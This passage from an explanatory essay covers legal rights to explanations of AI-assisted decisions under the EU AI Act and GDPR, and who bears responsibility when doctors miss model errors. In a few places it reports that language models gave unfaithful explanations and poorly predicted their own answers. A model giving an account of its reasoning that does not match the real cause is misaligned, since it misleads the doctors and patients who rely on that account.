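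The amendment did not postpone Article 86. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, dates that the amendment does not address stay the same, so the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A school could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then and that the right has no effect yet. The wording allows either view.

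The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a second right, which covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The research programme AlgoSoc concludes that the right in the AI Act matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the GDPR right to an explanation on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade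 secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible story about the customer's finances would not satisfy the Court if the score had another cause. The customer must also be able to understand the explanation. If the explanation says how different data would have changed the result, the company can test this by changing the customer's income, for example, and running the assessment again. It should not just ask a language model what would have happened, since the models tested by Javadov and colleagues were bad at predicting changes in their own answers.

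A decision can fall outside the GDPR right if a person reviews it, because the computer no longer decides alone, but a token review may not be enough. In an earlier case, C-634/21, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person has reviewed, because it applies to any decision taken "on the basis of" a listed system's output.

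A patient whose doctor used a model to help diagnose a mole will usually have neither right, because the doctor made the decision and diagnostic software is normally high-risk as a medical device, not under Annex III. The patient has to rely on national medical law, including the doctor's ordinary duty to explain a diagnosis.

### Who is responsible when the check fails?

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Its April 2024 policy, quoted by Ashoo, calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and says physicians should be accountable for any harm. The federation accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but expects them to interpret the output and justify their own decisions. Ashoo still treated the policy as the profession's position in October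 2026.

This policy requires doctors to have their own reasons for a decision, but not to know what caused the model's output. In the invented case, a doctor could not defend prescribing nitrofurantoin by pointing out that the model's four claims were true, because the fever and the pain in the patient's side were in the record and a careful reader would have found them.

Ashoo objects that the expectation made sense in 2024, but that research since then has shown that physicians often miss AI errors. The junior clinicians who caught 15.8% of hallucinations were doing essentially the job that the policy assigns. Ashoo also cites a 2026 study of GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models, which found evidence support rates of only 60% to 65% in their medical assessments. If a doctor misses an error, the policy makes the doctor responsible for the harm but has not made that harm less likely.

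The argument for holding doctors responsible is that whoever has the power to refuse the advice should answer for acting on it. A model cannot examine the patient, order a biopsy or lose a licence, and its developer has never met the patient. If doctors could blame the software, they would have less reason to read the record. Hospitals might also find it cheaper to buy a poor model and let staff accept its advice without checking it.

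Professionals can refuse a model's advice, but that power is of little use when they cannot tell that the advice is wrong. Responsibility should therefore depend on who could have found the error. A doctor should answer for overlooking a patient's fever. But suppose a model calls a harmless mole melanoma because of surgical ink in the photograph, and its explanation cites the mole's border, which really is ragged. The doctor cannot discover the effect of the ink by reading that explanation. The developer could have found it by testing photographs with and without ink, and the hospital could have found it by auditing the results. The doctor is still responsible for deciding whether to do a biopsy, but blaming the doctor for the hidden cause would not prevent similar errors.

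This division would also make the federation's position fairer. Read literally, accountability for "any harms" is stricter than ordinary negligence law, under which doctors are generally liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. A doctor who checked reasonably but missed an error that most colleagues would also have missed was not necessarily careless.

### What developers and hospitals owe

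Developers should disclose how often the model is wrong and for which patients. They should also disclose whether tests that changed the inputs supported its stated reasons. If they have not tested the reasons, they should say so beside the explanation, where the doctor will see it.

Hospitals control the conditions under which doctors check recommendations. If a doctor receives 30 recommendations a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the hospital has to set aside 90 minutes of the doctor's day for checking. If it requires a signature on every recommendation but provides no time to check, its records will show checks that probably didn't happen.

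The American exemption and the EU's classification both depend heavily on what a maker intends its software to do, which leaves a gap for general-purpose chatbots. A doctor who consults one may be using a product that nobody has assessed for medical use. The German trainees interviewed by Dreher and colleagues used AI almost daily. Hospitals should decide which tools their doctors may use and for what. In the EU, an organisation that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties once those duties apply.

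Hospitals also owe their staff feedback on whether the checks work. The law firm DLA Piper advises deployers to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring and training. This would let a hospital detect a model that keeps recommending the wrong drug if doctors notice and override it, but not the errors that doctors accept. The hospital therefore also has to review a sample of the recommendations that doctors followed.
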